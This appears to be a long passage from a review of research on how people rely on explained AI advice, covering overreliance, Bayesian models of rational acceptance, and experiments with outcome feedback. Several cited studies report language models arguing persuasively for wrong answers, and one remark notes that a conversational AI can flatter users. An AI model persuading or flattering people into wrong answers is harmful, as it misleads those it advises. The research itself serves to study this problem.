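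One recent study did measure what happened during use. The music service Deezer gives each user several personalised playlists a day, which used to have uninformative titles. *Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (Delcluze, Briand and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on millions of users in which a randomly chosen group saw titles written by a language model, such as "Indie Folk". The same algorithm generated the playlists for both groups.

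The new titles increased the share of users who played a recommended playlist by 24.9%, and the share who did so in at least three different weeks by 16.9%. They also increased Deezer's measure of satisfaction by 11.5%. The company counted users as satisfied if they saved tracks or listened for a long time without skipping much.

How good this result is depends on what the satisfaction figure is a percentage of. If it covers everyone in the test, the number of satisfied users grew more slowly than the number of listeners. Satisfied users per listener would then have changed by a factor of

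1.115 ÷ 1.249 = 0.89,

which is a fall of about 11%. The titles would have attracted many people who did not especially enjoy the playlists. If the figure covers only people who played one, a larger share of listeners were satisfied, and the titles probably helped people find music they liked. Either way, the titles describe the music without giving a reason to choose it, so the test provides only indirect evidence about explanations. Users also made no predictions before listening, so nobody can calculate how far the titles oversold a playlist.

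### Taste, sales and correct answers

In a hotel-review or maze experiment, the researcher knows the correct answer and can count how often people accept a wrong one. There is no correct answer to whether someone should read a novel. The nutrition app that recommended a disliked salad had the same problem. Bilgic and Mooney solve it by using the person's later opinion as the standard.

This standard is imperfect because the explanation may influence the later opinion too. Someone who has read that a film is hilarious may laugh more, or may rate it highly to stay consistent with their first rating. Either way, the two ratings would be close, and the explanation would seem more effective than it was.

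The providers of a recommendation may also have different goals from its recipients. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system normally wants correct diagnoses, as do its doctors. But a shop earns money when a customer buys a camera, so it may benefit from an explanation that exaggerates the camera's merits. Returned goods and lost customers limit this benefit, and a subscription service has more reason to care whether people enjoy what they choose. However, a company that tests explanations only by their effect on sales will tend to select persuasive ones, even if nobody intends to mislead customers.

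Tintarev and Masthoff had already found that people consider overselling less helpful than underselling, especially for expensive products. The average change in ratings treats the two errors as equal, so it understates the harm of a persuasive explanation.

### A before-and-after measure for AI advice

Most experiments on AI advice record only whether people accept it. Researchers could also ask people to estimate the chance that the recommendation is right, first after reading the explanation and again after examining the evidence thoroughly. Suppose a recruiter reads an AI's argument for hiring an applicant and thinks there is an 80% chance that the applicant is suitable. If the recruiter lowers this to 55% after studying the full application and interviewing the applicant, the explanation oversold the applicant by 25 percentage points.

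Over many applicants, the average difference would show whether explanations make people too favourable to the AI's recommendations. The correlation would separately show whether explanations help people distinguish the recommendations they later endorse from those they later reject. The measure could also detect persuasion that acceptance rates miss, since an explanation may make someone who was already going to agree much more confident without changing their answer.

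This method would be most useful for plans, drafts and other work that has no single right answer. Where researchers know the right answer, they should compare people's confidence with it directly, because a second opinion can also be wrong. The recruiter might remain too favourable even after the interview because the AI's argument affected which questions they asked. To check for this, researchers could have another group examine the same applicants without seeing the explanation. If that group put the chance at 45%, the recruiter's final estimate of 55% would still be ten points higher.

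The measure would add little where further examination cannot settle the question, as with fake hotel reviews.

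## Is accepting explained advice a bias or a reasonable inference?

A person who accepts a wrong recommendation may still have good reasons for doing so, because an adviser who is usually right can be worth following even against one's own judgment. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the experiments on explanations show a bias, meaning a systematic error in how people use information, or sensible behaviour that sometimes turns out badly.

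### A user who should accept every recommendation

Suppose a user has to choose between two answers. The AI is right 84% of the time and the user 70%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 decisions, they can expect these results:

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 588 | 252 |
| **AI wrong** | 112 | 48 |

The user and the AI disagree in 364 cases. The AI is right in 252 of them and the user in 112, so the odds favour the AI by 2.25 to 1. If nothing else distinguishes these cases, the user should follow the AI in all of them and will get 840 decisions right. No other policy would do better, but the user's measured overreliance is 100% because they accept all 160 wrong recommendations, including 112 where their own answer was right.

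The same odds follow from a short formula:

odds that the AI is right in a disagreement = (0.84 ÷ 0.16) × (0.30 ÷ 0.70) = 2.25.

The conclusion holds even if the errors are not independent, because the AI gets 140 more decisions right than the user and so must be right in most of their disagreements. But it assumes that the user is equally unsure of every answer. If the user has a 95% chance of being right on a particular question, the odds that the AI is right when they disagree fall to 5.25 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) = 0.28, and the user should keep their own answer.

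Fok and Weld argue that researchers should judge reliance by such expectations. They call the usual standard "outcome-graded" because it depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. Under their "strategy-graded" alternative, reliance is appropriate if people follow the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would. For example, someone who consults the best doctor in the world has not chosen badly just because the treatment fails.

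People can base this expectation on when the AI tends to be wrong, as well as on its overall record. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often fails there. Someone who knows that an AI rarely gives false positives can accept its positive results and examine the negative ones.

Raees and Papangelis use a stricter definition, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The user who follows the AI in all 364 disagreements does not meet it, even though that is the best policy available. An employer who pays that user to catch the AI's errors still has a problem, but the user's reasoning did not cause it.

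### How informative an explanation has to be

An explanation gives the user new evidence. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how often explanations look convincing for right answers and for wrong ones. After a convincing explanation,

new odds = old odds × (share convincing when right ÷ share convincing when wrong).

If explanations look convincing equally often for right and wrong answers, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 2.25. Even a fluent argument should then make the user no more willing to accept the advice.

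Now suppose explanations look convincing for 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A convincing explanation raises the odds that the AI is right to 2.25 × (0.80 ÷ 0.60) = 3, or a 75% chance. A weak one lowers them to 2.25 × (0.20 ÷ 0.40) = 1.125, or a 53% chance. Following the advice is still the better choice in both cases, so the explanation is informative but should not change the user's decision.

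Overriding the AI helps only if a weak explanation brings the odds that the AI is right below 1. If 20% of right answers have weak explanations, more than 45% of wrong answers must have them for this to happen. The table assumes that how convincing an explanation looks does not depend on the user's first answer.

| Convincing when right | Convincing when wrong | Odds after a weak explanation | Best response to a weak explanation | Wrong advice accepted in disagreements | Accuracy |
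|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 2.25 | Follow the AI | 100% | 84.0% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.125 | Follow the AI | 100% | 84.0% |
| 80% | 50% | 0.9 | Keep own answer | 50% | 84.6% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.5 | Keep own answer | 10% | 89.0% |

Between the second and third rows, a rational user goes from accepting a given amount of wrong advice in disagreements to accepting half as much, but accuracy rises by only about half a point. A large change in overreliance can therefore have very little effect on accuracy.

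An explanation can also lead a rational user to accept more wrong advice. Suppose the user is right 86% of the time, slightly more often than the AI. When they disagree, the odds that the AI, not the user, is right are 0.85, so without explanations the user always keeps their own answer. Now suppose the AI gives explanations, and the user finds them convincing in 80% of cases where the AI is right and 60% of cases where it is wrong. A convincing explanation raises the odds to 1.14, so the user now accepts 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice in disagreements. Their accuracy rises from 86% to about 87%. An experimenter would see acceptance rise for both right and wrong advice, and many would interpret this as a harmful effect of the explanations.

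### Evidence about the system or about one answer

If an AI explains all its recommendations, the presence of an explanation cannot help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones, but it could be evidence of how good the system is. Suppose a user thinks a new AI is equally likely to be good (right 84% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time), so its expected accuracy is 72%. The user also believes that 60% of good systems give explanations but only 40% of poor ones do. Seeing an explanation then raises the user's estimate of the chance that the system is good from 50% to 60%, and its expected accuracy to 74.4%. A user who is right 73% of the time without the AI should now follow it instead of ignoring it.

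This user takes the explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, which is reasonable if their belief about good and poor systems is reasonable. The inference fails in an experiment because researchers give the same AI's advice to everyone, with explanations for some people and without them for others. But participants may have no way of knowing this.

If people know that the system explains a random half of its answers, nothing they reasonably infer about the system gives them a reason to prefer the explained ones. If they still accept the explained answers more often, and the explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, they are making a mistake.

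### Relying too much and relying on the wrong answers

Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as how often a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and compare it with how often an ideal chooser would do so. For the user who is right 70% of the time and has no useful explanations, the ideal level is 100%, so that user relies on the AI too little whenever they keep their own answer and can never rely on it too much.

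Guo and colleagues point out a contradiction in earlier research. People working with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet studies using the outcome-based definition attribute most of the loss to accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on it too much. In the experiment on high-carbohydrate ingredients by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, for example, people who immediately saw explanations accepted most of the wrong advice, but they would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of the AI's advice.

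The calculation with highly informative explanations, which convince people of 80% of the AI's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, shows why Guo and colleagues separate reliance from discrimination. The ideal chooser follows the AI in 58% of disagreements and is right 89% of the time overall. Someone who always follows the AI relies on it too much and loses five percentage points of accuracy. Someone who follows it in a random 58% of disagreements relies on it the right amount but loses 11 points, because they follow it in the wrong cases.

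People often follow AI advice less than they should. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In 21% of all cases the AI disagreed with people and was right, and in 13% it disagreed and was wrong. People switched to the right advice only 34% of the time and rejected the wrong advice 80% of the time. They therefore got about 17.5 of every 34 disagreements right, and would have got 21 right by always following the AI. These are averages, and in some datasets people were more accurate than the AI.

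Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate people's ability to tell right advice from wrong from their general readiness to accept it. The theory's term for this readiness, "response bias", does not imply a mistake, since accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than its users. In a further 16 conditions that the researchers classed as explained advice, they found no clear overall pattern in either the ability or the readiness. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people given explained advice failed to switch to right advice in about half of cases and switched to wrong advice in about a third.

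### Experiments without a defined best response

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that an experiment can show a bias only if participants have enough information to work out the best response. Participants need to know the possible answers, the choices open to them, how the researchers will score those choices, and how the evidence relates to the truth. Researchers should compare people's choices with the best response to that evidence rather than with the outcome. For example, someone who brings an umbrella because rain was forecast has not made a mistake if it stays dry.

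Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some. In 25 of the 39, researchers judged decisions by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay. Fourteen paid everyone a flat amount.

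They illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment in which 500 people decide whether to book flights that might be delayed. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate, and they see its confidence in each prediction, which ranges from 50% to 100%. They lose 50 cents for each mistake. Some also see how each feature of the flight contributed to the prediction, and these people accept more wrong advice. The researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

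Hullman and colleagues object that the participants do not know how often flights are delayed or exactly what the confidence score means. The conclusion would be doubtful even with a clear score, because if the scores are accurate, no prediction is more likely to be wrong than right. Someone who knows nothing about flights can then do no better than accept every prediction. The people who accepted more wrong advice may therefore have been closer to this best policy.

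If researchers rely on participants' own knowledge instead of telling them everything, the experiment also tests whether participants' assumptions match the researchers'. Hullman and colleagues suggest collecting people's own predictions first and treating the task as a choice between those and the AI's.

Their argument leaves causal findings intact. A randomised experiment can establish that explanations made people accept more wrong advice, whether or not anyone reasoned badly. To identify a reasoning error, researchers have to find out where it occurred. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four possible sources of loss, which apply to explained advice as follows:

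- Prior beliefs: the person starts with a mistaken idea of how accurate the AI is.
- Reception: they misread the explanation or miss part of it.
- Updating: they give it more weight than its likelihood ratio justifies.
- Choice: they conclude that the AI is probably wrong but accept its answer anyway.

A persuasive one-sided argument would mainly cause errors in updating. A misleading competence cue would instead distort beliefs about the AI's accuracy.

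### The case for a bias

Those who see a bias can reply that missing information affects people with and without explanations equally, so it alone cannot explain why the two groups behave differently. The goal is also usually clear. A person asked whether a review is positive knows that the aim is to be right. Bansal and colleagues also paid participants for right answers and gave them confidence scores and immediate feedback, so participants had little reason to treat an explanation as further evidence of the AI's general ability.

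Acceptance can also rise when explanations contain no useful information, as it did with random highlights on hotel reviews. This is strong evidence that explanations can persuade people without informing them, but weaker evidence of bad reasoning, because participants did not know that the highlights were random. The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* has the same limitation, since its participants may not have known that agreement between the AI's verdicts was uninformative.

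In Lai and Tan's study, telling people that the AI was right only 50% of the time still raised their acceptance of its advice. This response is harder to defend, because learning that an AI is no better than a coin toss should not make anyone trust it more unless they had expected it to do worse.

The best argument for a bias is that an ideal user would never do worse on average with an explanation, because they could ignore it. If explanations reliably lower people's overall performance, people must be misreading them, misusing them or starting from false beliefs. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed only from the case and the AI's prediction adds nothing for an ideal user, because that user could already extract all the relevant information from these. Real people may still benefit because an explanation makes the information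 easier to use.

The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues come close to showing this. People who saw the model's formula had more of the information they needed, yet they were usually worse at correcting inflated prices and showed no detectable benefit on ordinary apartments.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reanalysed the review experiments. On beer reviews, showing evidence for both answers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 3). This is only modest evidence of a bias, because it was the clearest fall among eight comparisons. On hotel reviews, random heatmaps raised accuracy by seven points (3 to 10). The AI was much more accurate than the participants, but they had been following it too rarely. The random heatmaps made them follow it more, which shows that a bias can improve decisions when it offsets another mistake.

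### What would settle the question

To find out whether acceptance is a bias, researchers would have to tell participants:

- how they will score answers, using the same rule for pay and for the analysis;
- how often the AI is right on the questions in the experiment, and how common each answer is;
- what any confidence score means;
- how the AI produces explanations, including whether it would argue just as readily for a wrong answer.

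Researchers would also have to record people's own answers and their confidence in them. They would show the AI's recommendation and ask for the probability that it is right, then show the explanation and ask again. A suitable payment rule deducts an amount proportional to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% then minimises the expected deduction by reporting 70%.

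Other people would rate how convincing the explanations are without knowing which answers are right, so that researchers could estimate the likelihood ratio. The experiment would also need separate groups that receive no explanation, an empty explanation or a real one.

Suppose raters find an AI's explanations convincing for 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. When a user who is right 70% of the time disagrees with the AI, a convincing explanation should raise their estimate that the AI is right from 69% to 75%. A user who raises it to 90% is treating the explanation as three times as informative as it is, which is a bias even if they would have followed the AI anyway. A user who reports 75% and accepts the advice is being reasonable, even when the advice is wrong. If a user puts the chance below 50% and still accepts, accepting is the mistake, unless checking takes too much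 effort or they have another reason to defer.

An empty explanation provides a simpler test. If people know the AI's accuracy and know that the explanation contains no information, it should not change how likely they think the advice is to be right, so any reliable increase would be a bias.

Such an experiment would differ from ordinary use, where people may not know how accurate an AI is on their kind of question. Without that knowledge, even someone who reasons well may accept too much wrong advice. Giving them a reliable accuracy figure could help more than training them to evaluate explanations.

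## Whether feedback on outcomes reduces overreliance

People who get outcome feedback, meaning they learn the correct answer after each decision, can work out how far to trust an AI. They can learn how often it is right and which explanations tend to accompany its errors. Only the second lesson makes them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

### What people can learn from outcomes

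Someone who learns how often an AI is right will change how readily they accept all its advice, right or wrong. If they expected it to be right 70% of the time and learn that it is right 84% of the time, they will probably accept more of its errors, but their decisions can still improve overall. A user who is right 70% of the time, and equally unsure of every answer, should follow this AI in every disagreement. Feedback that worked perfectly would therefore lead them to accept all of its errors, raising their overreliance to 100%.

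Learning which explanations go with errors is slow because it requires seeing errors. In 50 decisions with an AI that is right 84% of the time, a user sees 42 right answers and only eight wrong ones. That is enough to estimate the AI's overall accuracy with a standard error of

√(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 50) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

Now suppose explanations look convincing for 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The user's estimate of this 30-point difference has a standard error of

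√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 42 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 8) = 0.19, or 19 percentage points.

About one user in seven would find at least six of the eight wrong explanations convincing, and so would have little reason to think that explanations reveal anything. A user would need about 150 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, even if they remembered every case and knew what to look for. Users would learn even more slowly with a more accurate AI, since one that is right 95% of the time makes only two or three errors in 50 decisions.

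Feedback may also help people get better at the task itself, which would let them catch errors without learning anything about the AI. *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025) distinguishes learning from an AI, which improves a person's own decisions, from learning about it, which improves how they weigh its advice. In an experiment where 288 people predicted house prices, models with visible rules improved people's later unaided predictions, especially when the rules were simple. Models with hidden or more complex rules made people less likely to discount good advice. People who were already good at the task did best with hidden rules.

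*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that lasting learning comes from checking the evidence. If so, people could learn less from the same feedback when an AI seems reliable, because they check less. The theory still needs testing, but it draws on three experiments about the nutrients in meals. In these experiments, people learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation, and from a correct explanation that came after their own answer.

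### Comparing studies with and without feedback

The most optimistic evidence comes from *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025). They checked which of the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, which had found that explanations made no difference on average, gave outcome feedback. Only ten did, and none of those compared people with and without feedback.

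The researchers measured each team's performance with Hedges' g, the standardised difference that Vaccaro and colleagues used. It is positive when the team does better than either the person or the AI working alone.

| | With feedback: g (95% interval) | Without feedback: g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |

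Among studies with explanations, teams did better by 0.60 in those that gave people feedback (95% interval 0 to 0.94). There was no evidence that feedback mattered in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

The clearest result in the table is that teams with explanations but no feedback performed worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The estimate for teams with both explanations and feedback is much less certain, and its interval includes slightly worse performance. It comes from only four studies, and results from the same study often share a task and an AI, so they provide less information than the same number of independent experiments would.

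The studies also differ in ways other than feedback. One of the four, by Bansal and colleagues, matched the AI's accuracy to that of its users. All of its teams achieved complementary performance, including those that saw no explanations, so the matching may explain much of the apparent benefit of feedback. Since g compares a team with its members, it also doesn't measure whether people accepted fewer wrong recommendations.

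Few studies in the field look for learning. Of the ten that gave feedback, only three examined how people's use of the AI changed from one item to the next. Berger and colleagues ran this analysis on three published datasets. They report that people learned during the experiments, and that human-AI teams look better when the analysis accounts for this learning.

### Feedback and explanations in the same experiment

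Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, randomly varied both feedback and explanations. In two experiments, 1,511 participants read about couples from a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some saw no explanation, while others saw a bar chart of which factors influenced the AI's estimates in general or its estimate for that couple. Half the groups learned after each revised estimate whether the couple had gone on a second date.

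The table shows 95% intervals for the effects, in standard deviations. A negative effect on error is an improvement.

| | Weight of advice, experiment 1 | Weight of advice, experiment 2 | Error, experiment 1 | Error, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.16 to 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.44 | −0.27 to −0.06 | −0.17 to 0.06 |
| General explanation | 0.01 to 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.04 | −0.11 to 0.12 |
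| Explanation for the couple | −0.004 to 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.30 | −0.15 to 0.06 | −0.11 to 0.12 |

Feedback clearly made people rely on the AI more, while explanations had smaller and less consistent effects. Feedback reduced people's errors in the first experiment but not detectably in the second, and explanations did not detectably reduce errors in either.

Explanations also did not become detectably more useful when people received feedback. This counts against the pattern that Berger and colleagues found across studies, and it is stronger evidence because the experiment used random assignment. However, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and participants made only ten scored estimates each. At the AI's accuracy of about 79% on new data, they would have seen about two errors, too few to learn which explanations to distrust.

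Ahn and colleagues also looked at why people relied on the AI much more but improved only a little. Their version of the weight of advice keeps its sign, so it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. If someone first says 40% and the AI says 60%, a final answer of 70% overshoots the advice and 30% contradicts it. Feedback raised overshooting from 8.5% to 21.3% of cases and contradiction from 3.2% to 6.6%. The researchers attribute the small gain in accuracy to both, but their own analysis gives less reason to fault overshooting. Errors kept falling as the weight rose to about 2, and the benefit shrank only beyond that.

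Part of the improvement could also come from bolder answers rather than better judgement, because error was measured as the distance between the estimate and the outcome, which counts as 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks a second date has a 70% chance has an expected error of 42 points if they say so, but only 30 if they answer 100%. However, the researchers also measured squared error, which does not reward exaggeration.

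In the item-by-item data, people seemed to react to the latest outcome. After following advice that made their estimate worse, those with feedback gave the next piece of advice less weight, and their next estimate tended to be less accurate. One mistake about one couple is weak evidence of whether the AI is right about the next. But this analysis was exploratory, and people without feedback also tended to do worse after harmful advice (p = 0.053), even though they could not have known it was harmful.

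### Explanations that still raised acceptance

Feedback does not reliably stop explanations from raising acceptance of wrong advice. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every item whether they were right, yet explanations still appeared to increase overreliance on two of the three tasks. Participants also described how they had used the AI, and only 12 of 409 mentioned changing strategy along the way. One person judging book reviews stopped taking the AI's advice after getting two answers wrong. Another, judging beer reviews, got several wrong on their own and then followed the AI every time. Both changed how much they trusted the AI overall, but neither mentioned learning to recognise a bad explanation.

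*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result with written explanations. Its 320 participants predicted whether people earned more than a certain income or whether students would pass a course. They saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time, and learned the correct answer after each of 20 items. Some saw only the prediction, while the rest also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

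People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = 0.03). Persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect (p < 0.09), and extremely persuasive ones seemed to have less effect. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.44). An exploratory analysis suggests this was because many of the extra predictions people accepted were wrong, though the researchers report no significance test for this. Participants earned a flat $5, so they had little financial reason to learn from their mistakes.

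Alufaisan and colleagues also gave participants feedback, but explanations did not detectably raise acceptance in their experiment. None of these studies had a group without feedback, so feedback may have weakened the effect of explanations even where explanations still raised acceptance.

### A good record before a wrong answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this more directly by varying feedback, the AI's record and whether the AI argued for its answer. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them. Some discussed each question with the language model GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. Others saw only a line naming one answer as correct. The advice on the first four of these five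 questions was either always right or always wrong.

On the last question, the AI always gave a wrong answer after the student had confidently answered correctly. The table shows how many students switched to the AI's answer.

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
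| Bare answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Feedback made students less likely to accept a wrong answer from an AI that had been wrong before, but more likely to accept one from an AI that had been right. In conversations, these effects nearly cancelled out. Averaged over good and bad records, students accepted the wrong answer 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without it. Feedback taught them about the AI's record, but this did not help them notice when a usually reliable AI had made a mistake.

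Feedback also did not reduce the advantage of arguing. On the same averages, a conversation raised acceptance of the wrong answer by about 28 percentage points over a bare answer when students received feedback, and by about 26 when they did not. A fixed explanation might lose its effect sooner, because in a conversation the AI can also respond to objections and flatter the user.

In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students who had just learned that the AI was wrong four times in a row still adopted its next answer 61% of the time on questions they were unsure about. Across all the track records tested, students accepted the AI's final answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later experiment, people who were confident in their first answers accepted 78% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones from the newer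 model GPT-5. This is weak evidence that they could tell right answers from wrong ones (p = 0.06), but because everyone received feedback, that ability may have come from what they already knew rather than from the feedback.

Some of these AIs were wrong every time, which is unusual and makes their record easy to learn. After four questions, people using an AI that is right 84% of the time would have much less evidence of how accurate it is.

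### Feedback combined with payment

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the best evidence that people can get better at telling right AI advice from wrong. In its third study, 450 people solved reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a particular wrong answer. They could consult an AI, which gave either the right answer or, with equal confidence, the tempting one. One group learned after each puzzle whether they were right, earned 20 cents for each right answer and entered a lottery. The other group received neither feedback nor bonuses.

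| When people consulted the AI | Feedback and bonuses | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 92.2% | 87.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 42.3% | 20.0% |

People who received feedback and bonuses accepted more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice, which a general change in trust cannot explain. They still accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

Feedback may not have caused the improvement, because the same people also received the bonuses. On one puzzle that participants attempted without the AI, the group with feedback and bonuses was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the other group. They were evidently trying harder or had become better at the puzzles, and either would help them catch wrong advice. Extra effort would help less with a fake hotel review, because people can't check the answer by thinking it through, as they can with these puzzles.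 The study did not compare explained with unexplained advice, so it cannot show whether people became better at judging explanations.

### Longer use and missing outcomes

Single sessions may be too short for the slower kind of learning. Of the 370 results that Berger and colleagues examined, 332 came from studies with one session, and the median number of decisions was 30. If the AI is right 84% of the time, a participant making 30 decisions would see about five errors. Someone who uses the same system every day would see that many in a week or less.

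More experience with AI does not guarantee better judgment, however. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people's problem-solving with AI over three waves. Participants became better at distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate uses of AI, but they may have moved towards overreliance on it for complex technical tasks. One possible reason is that people who cannot verify an answer may never find out that it was wrong. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, where students received no feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of them on the next question, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times.

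At work, people often learn the outcome too late for it to help. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and by then has forgotten the AI's explanation and may be using a different model. Other outcomes have many causes. Jones and colleagues give the example of job applications, where a rejection does not show that the AI's advice was bad. Questions about history, politics or personal relationships may never have a clear answer.

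Feedback is also hard to interpret when a single outcome reflects many pieces of advice. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), people played games with advice from several AIs at each decision and received a score at the end. Players cannot tell from a low score which adviser was at fault, or on which move.

Even occasional mistakes in the feedback slow learning considerably. Suppose the feedback is wrong in 10% of cases for the AI that is right 84% of the time, with explanations that look convincing for 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Out of 50 decisions, the user would see about 11 apparent errors, four of which were actually right answers. The difference between right and wrong answers in how often explanations look convincing would appear to be 18 percentage points instead of 30, and the user would need almost twice as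 many decisions to detect it.

Some decisions prevent anyone from finding out that they were wrong. If an AI wrongly recommends refusing a loan and the officer agrees, nobody learns that the applicant would have repaid. The officer sees outcomes only for the loans they granted, so they can keep accepting a persuasive but mistaken argument for refusal indefinitely.

Designers can provide some of the missing information in other ways. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying the AI's confidence significantly improved how well people's reliance matched its correctness, while written explanations made no significant difference. An organisation could also pool the outcomes that do arrive. If one user sees eight errors in 50 decisions, 100 users who each make 50 different decisions would see about 800, enough to find out which kinds of explanation accompany errors and to warn everyone about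 them.
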